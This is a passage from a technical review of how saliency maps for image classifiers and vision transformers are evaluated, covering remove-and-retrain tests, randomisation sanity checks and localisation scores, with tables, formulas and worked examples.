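5. Do the same at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and compare the accuracies with those for a random ranking.

After removal and retraining, lower accuracy indicates a better map. Keep and retrain (KAR) instead keeps the top-ranked pixels and blanks the rest, so a good map should keep accuracy high. A second control was the Sobel filter, which marks edges in the image without using the model.

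Hooker and colleagues ran both tests for 18 methods on ImageNet and two smaller datasets, one of birds and one of food. They made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. The table gives some of the ImageNet accuracies in percent.

| Ranking | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 |
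| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 53.38 |

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a gradient variant that discards negative signals during the backward pass) all did worse than random in the removal column. The two methods that beat random start from the gradient maps of 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares these maps and averages them, while VarGrad takes their variance. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring, did not beat random, and squaring a single map helped only a little. Hooker and colleagues had no firm explanation, but they noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

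The order in the second column is nearly the reverse of the first. Hooker and colleagues set KAR aside because its scores lie close together, but the pattern deserves attention. With Integrated Gradients, a new network does better on either the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked tenth of the pixels than on a random tenth. That would make sense if the network were learning from the positions of the blanks.

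### What the holes give away

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how this happens. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the altered image. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The accuracy of a retrained model depends on $I(x';C)$, which splits into three parts:

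$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The first part is the information the altered image gives about the class once the mask is known, which is what ROAR is supposed to measure. The second is the information the mask gives about the class by itself. The third is the information the mask would still add once the altered image is known. If every hole has the same flat colour, a network can find the holes easily, so the third part is close to zero and the second counts in full.

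Suppose a task's classes are "left" and "right", depending on where an object stands. A faithful map ranks the object's pixels first, so ROAR blanks them. The retrained network learns that a blank patch on the left means "left". Its accuracy stays perfect, so the faithful map gets the worst possible score.

This leakage is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached nearly 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

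To make the fill hard to spot, Rong and colleagues replace each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where removed pixels touch, their averages depend on each other, so the method solves for them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averaging. The researchers ranked eight attribution methods with this fill and with a fixed colour, and measured how well different versions of the test agreed.

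| Rankings compared | Rank correlation, fixed colour | Rank correlation, noisy fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first against least important first, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first against least important first, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retraining against no retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retraining against no retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

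Because retraining hardly changed the ranking once the fill was better, remove and debias (ROAD) omits it. ROAD took 33 seconds per method, compared with 3,903 for ROAR. It is the older kind of removal test with a more careful fill. The high correlations are a good reason to prefer that fill, at least for convolutional networks, but two versions of a test can also agree because they share a bias.

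### What a new model can learn instead

A more basic difficulty is that ROAR judges a map of the original model by the accuracy of a retrained one. For the earlier classifier that recognises boats by the water, a faithful map ranks the water first. ROAR blanks the water, and the retrained model learns to recognise hulls instead. Accuracy barely drops, so the map scores poorly even though it correctly identified what the original model relied on.

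Hooker and colleagues argue that, although retraining changes the model, a drop in accuracy means the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't drop, either those pixels didn't matter or other pixels carry the same information. In the second case, testing at several removal levels should show a sudden drop at the higher levels, once the duplicates are removed too. They accept that the argument fails for models that ignore some of their inputs altogether, such as very small decision trees, unless the researcher recomputes the map after each retraining, but they consider it sound for deep networks. The boat classifier is a deep network that makes little use of the hull, so the exception may be wider than they allow.

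Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this with a two-pixel image. Each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals the first pixel. One map gives a score of 2 to whichever pixel the model relies on and 1 to the other. If the model relies on the second pixel, ROAR removes that pixel, and a new model still predicts the label perfectly from the first. A second map always scores the first pixel slightly higher, so it carries no information about the model. With this map, ROAR removes the first pixel and accuracy falls to chance, so the uninformative map gets the better score.

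The example is a case of a general result, the data processing inequality, that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Altering a finished map without using the image, the label or the model therefore can't add information about the model. Song and colleagues tested two such alterations, a slight Gaussian blur and a filter that gives each pixel the highest score in its neighbourhood. They used nine kinds of map, three image datasets and three removal levels, always with ResNets. The blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. The filter improved them in 74 and 76, respectively.

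This alone doesn't prove that the blurred maps were less faithful, because blurring can average out noise and so improve the ranking, even though it adds no information. The comparison of two random rankings is stronger evidence. On a dataset of bird photographs, retrained networks reached 70.99% accuracy after losing half their pixels at random, but only 28.15% after losing a random rectangle of the same area. Neither ranking depends on a model, yet the difference between them is larger than most of those between real methods. This result also undermines the argument that a drop in accuracy points to pixels the original model used.

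ROAR therefore favours maps whose high scores lie together. Across methods, the smoothness of the masks accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the removal level. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared may succeed partly because they remove whole objects. The bias would matter a lot for vision transformers, because rollout and similar methods score whole patches, while a pixel gradient gives a speckled map. A fair comparison would at least put every map on the same grid and shuffle blocks, not single pixels, for the random control. Song and colleagues ask researchers to report the smoothness of the maps next to the ROAR score, not to abandon ROAR.

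### GOAR and the choice of pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to removing pixels at all. Suppose that images of two classes differ by 1 at pixel A, by 2 at pixel B and by almost nothing at pixel C. One map ranks the pixels B, A, C, and another ranks them A, B, C. A retrained network can separate the classes until both A and B are removed, so the two maps get the same score although only the first has the order right. The result also depends on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate them so that the whole difference lies along one axis, the network can no longer separate the classes once that coordinate is removed.

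GOAR treats the map as a direction and subtracts it from the image with increasing strength, so that the information fades gradually. It trains a new network at each strength. Subtraction leaves traces of the map in the image, and these leak the class much as holes do. GOAR therefore uses a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise, to make each result look more like a natural image. Without this step, every method scored worse than random.

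Park and colleagues tested GOAR on simple models whose weights show which features matter, so the right answer is known. On a table of census data, GOAR's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the overlap between each method's top features and the true ones. For ROAR the correlation was −0.75, so it tended to rank the worse methods higher.

The GOAR paper's image experiments used only small convolutional networks, and the paper concedes that removing pixels is acceptable if the aim is to rank them by importance, as it is for most saliency maps for vision transformers. GOAR also suits gradients better than rollout, because gradients have a signed value for each colour of each pixel, while rollout has one positive number per patch. Subtracting a rollout map would mostly darken parts of the image, and it is hard to see why that should remove what those patches contributed.

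### Training once on random holes

Mask leakage arises because the saliency method determines which parts of the training images are masked. Some later tests instead train on images with random masks, which can't reveal the class. One training run is then enough to test every saliency method.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the classifier on images with random parts removed, up to a fixed share. The test then removes a random selection of the top-ranked pixels, never more than that share, so the test images resemble the training images. To check the measure, Zheng and colleagues degraded a good attribution method in steps with random changes, so they knew the correct order of the resulting methods. F-Fidelity recovered that order better than earlier measures on images, text and time series.

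Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, remove one patch at a time. They blank one random patch in half of the training images and fine-tune the model for 30 epochs (passes through the data). Then they delete each patch of a test image in turn and correlate the drop in the class score with the map's total for that patch. After fine-tuning, ViT-B/16's accuracy on intact images rose from 81.43% to 82.74%. With the most damaging patch deleted from each image, it rose from 57.92% to 64.55%, so part of the original damage came from the blank patch itself.

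This test removes only one patch at a time, so it can't detect duplicated evidence such as the bicycle's two wheels. Fine-tuning may also change what the model relies on, though Hesse and colleagues found little sign of this.

### Retraining on vision transformers

ROAR runs on vision transformers appear to be rare, probably because they take so much computing. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods at five removal levels with three repeats, which requires 120 training runs, and it restricts ROAR to CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have taken too much computing. ROAR also needs a saliency map for every training image, which takes a long time with slow methods. In one set of measurements, RISE took 8.2 seconds per image for ViT-Base on a single graphics card. At that rate, the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet would take about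 four months.

Those measurements come from Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*. They ran retraining tests on ViT-Base and ViT-Small, and limited the computation by using ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes and 9,469 training images. Their method, ViT Shapley, trains a second transformer to predict each patch's Shapley value, which is the change in the class probability when the patch joins a set of visible patches, averaged over all possible sets.

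To hide patches, they block attention to the corresponding tokens, which has the same effect as dropping them. Other work suggests that retraining barely alters a vision transformer whose tokens are dropped. Covert and colleagues found this to hold only up to a point: without fine-tuning, predictions drifted from those for the full image once more than about a quarter of the patches were missing. They therefore fine-tuned the classifier on random sets of patches. The fine-tuned model $g$ learns to reproduce the original model's output $f(x)$, not the true label, and the ideal result is

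$$g(x_s) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid x_s\big]$$

where $x_s$ is the visible part of the image. In words, $g$ gives the original model's average prediction over all images that share the visible patches.

This keeps the test closer to the model being explained than ROAR does, but it doesn't fully solve the problem with the boat. Most images with that hull also contain water, so $g$ still predicts "boat" when only the hull is visible. A map that correctly ranks the water first would receive a low score.

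The table gives deletion areas for the fine-tuned ViT-Base on ImageNette and on MURA, a set of X-rays that doctors labelled normal or abnormal. Lower areas are better.

| Method | ImageNette | MURA |
|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.691 | 0.307 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.779 | 0.551 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.793 | 0.592 |
| RISE | 0.860 | 0.573 |
| Attention rollout | 0.880 | 0.692 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.937 | 0.681 |
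| Random | 0.951 | 0.847 |

ViT Shapley has an advantage here because it learned from the same fine-tuned model's responses to hidden patches. Among the other methods, last-layer attention beats rollout on both datasets, whereas Chefer and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet without fine-tuning. The images also differ, so fine-tuning may not be the cause of the reversal.

Covert and colleagues also plotted accuracy as they removed the top-ranked patches, in four versions of the test. Accuracy fell fastest under ViT Shapley's rankings with the fine-tuned classifier, and also with a separate model trained from the start on random patches. In the third version, which follows ROAR and trains on images blanked according to each map, several other methods overtook ViT Shapley. The fourth version repeated the third without position embeddings, and accuracy again fell fastest under ViT Shapley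 while few patches were missing. The pattern was the same for ViT-Small.

They attribute the third result to mask leakage, and the fourth result supports this explanation. Without position embeddings, a transformer has no record of where any patch came from. All blank patches look alike, and every image has the same number of them, so they carry no information about the class.

The design of the test probably made the leak worse. Covert and colleagues computed each map for the image's true class, in both the training and test sets, so the label influenced which patches were removed. A method whose maps differ strongly between classes, such as ViT Shapley, then leaks more than a class-independent one such as rollout. This kind of ROAR run therefore penalizes methods for being class-specific. Removing the position embeddings eliminates that penalty, but it also discards the layout of the visible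 patches and makes the retrained network even less like the one the maps were meant to explain.

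## The randomisation view: a map must change when the model does

A randomisation test keeps the image the same and changes the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, recomputed the saliency map and compared it with the original. If the maps match, the original doesn't depend on what the network learned, so it can't help anyone find a fault in the trained network.

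The same reasoning applies to training labels. Suppose someone trains a network on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct diagnoses, the maps can't explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

Unlike the removal and retraining tests, this approach does not require choosing a fill or running the network on damaged images. It also exposes flaws in maps that can score well on the other tests. In the two-pixel example of Song and colleagues, a map that always scored the first pixel higher did well under ROAR. It would fail here, because no change to the model can alter it. A method that drew the same blob in the middle of every picture would also fail, though it might do well in a deletion test on photographs with centred objects.

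The test can rule a method out, but passing it doesn't show that the patches the method ranks first are the ones that matter. Sarpong and Commey call both checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative. For example, a map of random numbers seeded by the network's weights would change completely when the weights changed. A method that reversed the ranking in a faithful map would also do exactly as well as the original, because reversing the rankings from both before and after randomisation leaves the correlation between them unchanged.

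### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in two ways. Cascading randomisation starts at the output and works down:

1. Compute the map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random values, and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
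4. Plot the similarity between each new map and the original against the number of randomised layers.

If $E(x;\theta)$ is the map for image $x$ under the trained weights $\theta$, and $\theta^{(k)}$ are the weights after randomising the top $k$ layers, the plot shows

$$s_k = \mathrm{sim}\big(E(x;\theta),\, E(x;\theta^{(k)})\big)$$

The curve should fall as $k$ grows. For Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, Adebayo and colleagues went through 17 blocks of layers in turn, replacing each block's filter weights, biases and normalisation variables with random values. The results were the same whether the values came from a normal or a uniform distribution.

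The other form randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights everywhere else. This isolates each layer's effect, whereas in a cascade a map may change at the fifth step only because the four layers above are already random. It can also show that a method ignores part of the network. Attention rollout, for instance, can't change when only the classification head is random, because its formula doesn't use the head.

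*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also lists cascades that run from the bottom up. The direction matters, since *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a top-down cascade leaves some activation statistics nearly intact, so even a sound method's maps stay somewhat similar.

### Measuring whether two maps agree

Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$, and no scores are tied, then for $n$ pixels

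$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Adebayo and colleagues computed it on both the signed scores and their absolute values. Taking absolute values removes the distinction between strong evidence for a class and strong evidence against it.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows of the two maps, which were five pixels wide in the 2018 tests. For windows $a$ and $b$ with mean scores $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

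$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. The average over all windows is the score for the pair of maps.

A third measure compares edges. It divides each map into cells, here 16 by 16 pixels, and records how strongly the scores change in each direction within a cell. The Pearson correlation between these histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) is high when two maps share the same outlines, even if they rank the pixels differently. For LIME, *Playing the network backward* reports a HOG correlation of about 0.86 after randomisation, but a low rank correlation. The HOG correlation stays high because LIME's superpixels come from the image and keep their borders when the model changes.

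Some later work uses cosine similarity, which can mislead when maps are smooth and positive, as many attention-based maps are. Take four patches with these scores:

| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map from the trained network | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Map from the random network | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

The cosine is the sum of the products divided by the product of the two lengths:

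$$\cos = \frac{130 + 132 + 132 + 130}{\sqrt{534}\,\sqrt{534}} = \frac{524}{534} \approx 0.98$$

By this measure the maps are almost identical, but they rank the patches in exactly opposite orders, so their Spearman correlation is −1. The cosine is high because all eight scores are close to 11.5, and the differences between patches are small by comparison. Subtracting each map's mean first turns the cosine into the Pearson correlation, which is also −1 here.

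A similarity score also has to be compared with the score of unrelated maps before it can be called low. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise, and the average similarity had an absolute value below 0.002 on every measure. This baseline suits speckled pixel maps, but maps enlarged from a vision transformer's 14 by 14 grid are much smoother, and two of them may resemble each other simply because photographers tend to centre their subjects.

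*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, which compares convolutional and transformer encoders, uses a stricter floor, the similarity to a map of a different image from the same class. It also sets a ceiling by training 25 classification heads, splitting them into two halves and measuring how well the maps from the two halves agree. A map that stays near this ceiling after randomisation is not responding to the model.

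### Which methods failed in 2018

Besides Inception v3, Adebayo and colleagues tested a small convolutional network and a plain multilayer perceptron. They trained both on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The weight tests had these results:

| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | map changed |
| Grad-CAM | map changed |
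| Gradient times input | signs changed, outline of the object stayed |
| Integrated Gradients | signs changed, outline of the object stayed |
| Guided Backprop | almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | almost no change |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map, so it has Guided Backprop's fine detail and evidently the same fault. The failures occurred across all the networks and datasets, whether layers were randomised in a cascade or one at a time.

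Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained to estimate children's age from bone X-rays and computed a Guided Backprop map before and after replacing all its weights with random values. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor who found the first reassuring would have been just as reassured by the map from an untrained network.

Whether Integrated Gradients passes depends on the measure. The signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG all stayed high, and a person could still make out the bird in the map after several blocks had been randomised. Adebayo and colleagues did not class the method as a clear pass or a clear failure.

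Grad-CAM passed the test less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed at the top of the plot, along with those of Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM maps are enlarged from a coarse grid, so they are nearly flat within a window five pixels wide. Two nearly flat windows with similar means get a high SSIM whatever the larger pattern looks like, which probably explains the result. Most vision transformer maps also come from a coarse grid, so a high SSIM alone would be weak evidence against them.

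### Why the outline survives

Integrated Gradients multiplies its averaged gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, which does not depend on the model. For a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ with a black baseline, the score of pixel $i$ is $w_i x_i$. If the weights are random, the gradient map is noise, but the Integrated Gradients map is a noisy copy of the image.

Five pixels from a row of a handwritten digit show the effect on the similarity measures. The stroke covers pixels 3 and 4, and the background is black.

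| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Gradient, random | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Brightness × gradient, trained | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Brightness × gradient, random | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

If we ignore the signs, the rank correlation between the two gradient rows is 0. Multiplying each row by the brightness raises it to 0.875, because both maps are then zero on the background and non-zero on the stroke. With the signs included, the correlation between the products is −1. A heat map that shows only absolute values would therefore look much the same for both networks, although the parts of the stroke that support the class in one network count against it in the other.

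Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured how much of the similarity comes from this factor. They ran a cascade on an Inception network, using Integrated Gradients with and without the multiplication. Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer on, and SSIM was almost half as high. The Spearman correlation was near zero for both versions from the first step, so a researcher who reported only that number would have missed the difference. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier.

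Without the multiplier, the scores no longer add up to the change in the model's output. The multiplier is also reasonable in itself. In a linear model, $w_i x_i$ is what pixel $i$ contributes to the score, and a black pixel contributes nothing. The mistake is to treat the outline as evidence of what the network learned.

The problem was much smaller for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the cascade on BERT, a language transformer that represents each word piece as a long vector. The multiplication happens entry by entry, and the products are summed to give one score per word piece. Positive and negative products tend to cancel in that sum, and the maps changed as soon as the first layer was randomised.

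For vision transformers, which case applies depends on the saliency method. Integrated Gradients on pixels includes the image as a factor whatever network it explains. Rollout, Transformer Attribution and Generic Attention Explainability build their maps from attention matrices and never multiply by pixel brightness, so an outline can't survive in them through that multiplication.

### The comparison with edge detectors

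Edge detectors, such as the Sobel filter used as a control in ROAR, use neither a model nor training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared an edge detector's output with saliency maps for the same photographs and found a striking resemblance, especially for Guided Backprop and its variants, whose maps also barely changed under randomisation. When they blanked everything in an image except its edges, the Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps still looked much the same.

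The comparison with an edge detector is an argument against judging maps by eye. Objects have edges, so an edge detector often highlights the parts a person considers relevant. Someone who expects the network to recognise a bird by its beak will see a sharply drawn beak and take it as confirmation.

Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why a convolutional network can act as an edge detector without any training. Their example has a single 3 by 3 filter $w$, applied everywhere in the image, followed by a ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) and a sum over all positions. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at an interior pixel is then

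$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

Only the on-off pattern of the nine surrounding positions varies from pixel to pixel. In a uniform region, all nine are on or all nine are off, and the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, some are on and others off, so the gradient differs from its value on either side. This happens for random filters as well as trained ones.

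Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may hold for deeper networks, and the plain gradient of a deep network passed their test. The argument also applies poorly to a vision transformer, which starts by multiplying separate patches by a matrix and has no small filter sliding across the image. Its maps may show other features of the architecture, such as the borders between patches.

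### Shuffling the labels

A network with random weights differs from a trained one in almost every respect. The label test makes a narrower comparison, between two trained networks that differ in what they had to learn. It builds on *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), which showed that standard image networks can fit completely random labels. With no rule to find, they memorise the label of each training image. The test has four steps:

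1. Shuffle the labels of the training set, so that each image gets a label at random.
2. Train a new network of the same design on it until it has memorised the labels. Adebayo and colleagues required more than 95% training accuracy.
3. Confirm that it does no better than guessing on new images.
4. Compute maps for the same test images with this network and with one trained on the true labels, and compare them.

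Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected pieces. Maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input again changed sign but kept the outline of the digit. Guided Backprop did better than in the weight test. Its maps visibly changed, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a person could have accepted them as explanations of a properly trained network. The paper's summary calls some methods independent of both the model and the labels, which is a stronger claim than the results of this test support.

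The choice of images also weakens the result, because a digit on a black background is the only thing a map could reasonably highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) makes this point against the weight test. It also applies here, since a network that has memorised the labels still has to tell the training images apart by their digits.

Later label tests mostly agree with the first. On MNIST, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients maps kept the digit's outline with the input multiplier and looked random without it. Their text maps changed when BERT was trained on shuffled labels. *Time to Focus* (2022) used recordings of pen movements made as people wrote letters, and found that rank correlations were low for all the attribution methods it compared. In that paper's weight test, Guided Backprop's maps stayed close to the original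 when the upper layers were random, while the correlation for every other method dropped by at least 0.5.

*Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) applies the test to a full-sized image classifier, VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, retrained on ImageNet with random labels. For a photograph of an ostrich, both the paper's own method and Integrated Gradients gave maps that looked completely different from the originals, and the Pearson and rank correlations were consistent with this. This looks more favourable to Integrated Gradients than the MNIST results, though one picture can't settle the question. A photograph has few pixels at exactly the baseline value, so the multiplier leaves a much weaker outline than it does on a black background.

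Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2023) used far more images in *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions*. Their method, IIA, extends Integrated Gradients by integrating over a network's internal layers as well as the image. They trained VGG-19 on shuffled ImageNet labels, compared 50,000 pairs of maps, and reported very low Spearman correlations. In one further example, using the small network LeNet-5 on MNIST, the map picks out the digit "1" only when the training labels are correct. *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023) reports the same result for a related method, DIX, in the same kind of test on VGG-19.

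Both papers count this as a pass. It is good evidence that the ranking of pixels depends on the labels, but Integrated Gradients also produced a low rank correlation while the outlines in its maps remained visible. SSIM or HOG scores for the 50,000 pairs would have shown whether outlines remained here too.

Researchers have also used variants of the test in other fields. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both randomisation tests to networks that locate objects, and *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* applies them to networks that read brain scans. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, on the diagnosis of glaucoma, flips only a random half of the training labels, which removes all the information in them because there are two classes. With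 more classes, some information would remain, so both networks could learn part of the same rule and the test would be easier to fail.

### No label test on a vision transformer

There appears to be no published label test on a vision transformer. Barkan and colleagues evaluated IIA on ViT-Base and ViT-Small with removal tests, but ran the label test only on convolutional networks, and the DIX paper did the same. Both methods passed the label test there, but IIA uses a different formula on each type of network. On a convolutional network, it combines activation maps with their gradients, while on a vision transformer it uses a version of rollout that multiplies each attention matrix by its gradient. A pass with one formula is therefore little evidence about the other.

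Other work on vision transformers has also used the weight test. *T-TAME* (2024) randomises the weights of ViT-B/16 and, separately, those of the small attention module it trains to produce its maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading randomisation to its own transformer design, and *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) adds a check that shuffles the image's pixels.

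The most likely reason for the gap is the effort the label test requires. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) describes the test as extremely time-consuming, because a network takes a long time to memorise random labels and needs specially chosen training settings. Still, unlike in ROAR, one such network is enough to test every saliency method, and a small dataset such as ImageNette would reduce the training time further.

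Anyone who runs the test has to decide whether to start training from pretrained or random weights. People often take a vision transformer pretrained on millions of images and fine-tune it for their task. If they fine-tune it on shuffled labels instead, it may keep much of what it learned before, and similar maps would then be hard to interpret. Training from random weights avoids this but takes longer.

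Many applications keep a pretrained transformer fixed and train only a new classification head on its class token. The attention matrices then don't depend on the head's training labels, so raw attention and rollout each produce the same maps for true and shuffled labels. No experiment is needed to know that both fail the label test, and neither can show how such a classifier tells its classes apart.

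## The localisation view: a good map should land on the object

A localisation test compares the saliency map with a box or outline that people have drawn around the labelled object. A map does well if its high scores fall inside. The test changes neither the image nor the model, which Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, consider a major advantage. Removal, retraining and randomisation tests change one or both, whereas a localisation test judges the map on the same model and the same kind of image that someone wants explained.

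The masks are also an independent reference, because annotators drew them without seeing any saliency map. Someone proposing a new method therefore has no fill or removal order to choose.

There is also a practical argument for localisation. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) points out that a list of all of a model's parameters would be a completely faithful explanation, but nobody could use it. An engineer looking for a fault has to be able to read the map, and a map that picks out a recognisable object is easier to read than one that scatters scores over the whole image.

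### Pointing at the object

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game, which uses only the highest-scoring pixel of a map. If that pixel lies on an object of the class in question, the map scores a hit. The accuracy for each class is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

and the final score is the average over classes. Zhang and colleagues allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object, because some of the maps they compared were only seven cells across. They computed each map for a class that was present in the image, whether or not the classifier had recognised it.

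Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on the VOC photographs. LRP on one of the networks scored 68.1%, slightly worse than this method, which ignores both the image and the model. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported results for a difficult subset, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other kind of object is present. Pointing at the centre scored 42.6% on this subset, while their own method reached 72.3% on its best network.

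The energy-based pointing game uses the whole map. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, add up the scores inside the object's box $B$ and divide by the total:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{p \in B} M_p}{\sum_{p} M_p}$$

Here $M_p$ is the score of pixel $p$, and all scores must be zero or positive. A flat map scores the fraction of the image that the box covers. Wang and colleagues therefore left out images in which the object filled more than half the picture.

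On 500 of the remaining ImageNet images, their method Score-CAM had 63.7% of its total score inside the box, compared with 48.1% for Grad-CAM. *IS-CAM* (2020) repeated the comparison on the same type of network with 2,000 random images, and the two methods scored 43.1% and 42.7%. Including large objects should have raised the scores, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain the drop. The maps may have been computed or rescaled differently.

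A box also contains background. Nishankar and colleagues found that the high scores of Grad-CAM and its relatives on a box-based measure came largely from saturation of the measure, and that exact masks gave a less flattering picture. Arras and colleagues use exact masks for two measures. Relevance mass accuracy is the formula above with the object's mask $G$ in place of the box. Relevance rank accuracy takes as many top-scoring pixels as the mask contains, $K = |G|$, and counts how many lie on the object:

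$$\mathrm{Rank} = \frac{|P_{\mathrm{top}\,K} \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Both measures need one positive number per pixel, but many methods give a signed number for each colour channel. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the channels and reported the best result for each method. This shows what a method can achieve, but a user without masks wouldn't know which way of combining the channels to pick.

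### Treating the map as a segmentation

Segmentation scores ask for more, because they reward a map for covering the whole object and nothing else. The researcher first marks every pixel whose score exceeds a threshold. True positives (TP) are marked pixels on the object, and false positives (FP) are marked pixels on the background. False negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN) are the unmarked pixels on the object and the background. With $n$ pixels in total,

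$$\text{pixel accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{n}$$

$$\text{mean IoU} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN} + \frac{TN}{TN + FP + FN}\right)$$

IoU stands for intersection over union, the overlap of two regions divided by the area they cover together. Mean IoU is the average of the IoU for the object and the IoU for the background.

Average precision needs no threshold. For each object pixel, it computes the share of pixels up to that point in the ranking that are on the object, then averages these shares. Papers report the mean over images as mAP.

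Suppose an image has ten patches and the object covers the first four. A map gives those four the scores 6, 2, 0.4 and 0.1, one background patch 1.5, and the rest zero. The mean score is 1, so a threshold at the mean marks two object patches and one background patch. The table shows the results for this map and for a second map made by squaring every score.

| Measure | Original scores | Squared scores |
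|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | hit |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Pixel accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mean IoU | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Average precision | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Squaring the map doesn't affect its deletion curve, but here it raises one localisation score and lowers another. The squared map concentrates on a single patch of the object, so a larger share of its relevance falls on the object, but it covers less of the object.

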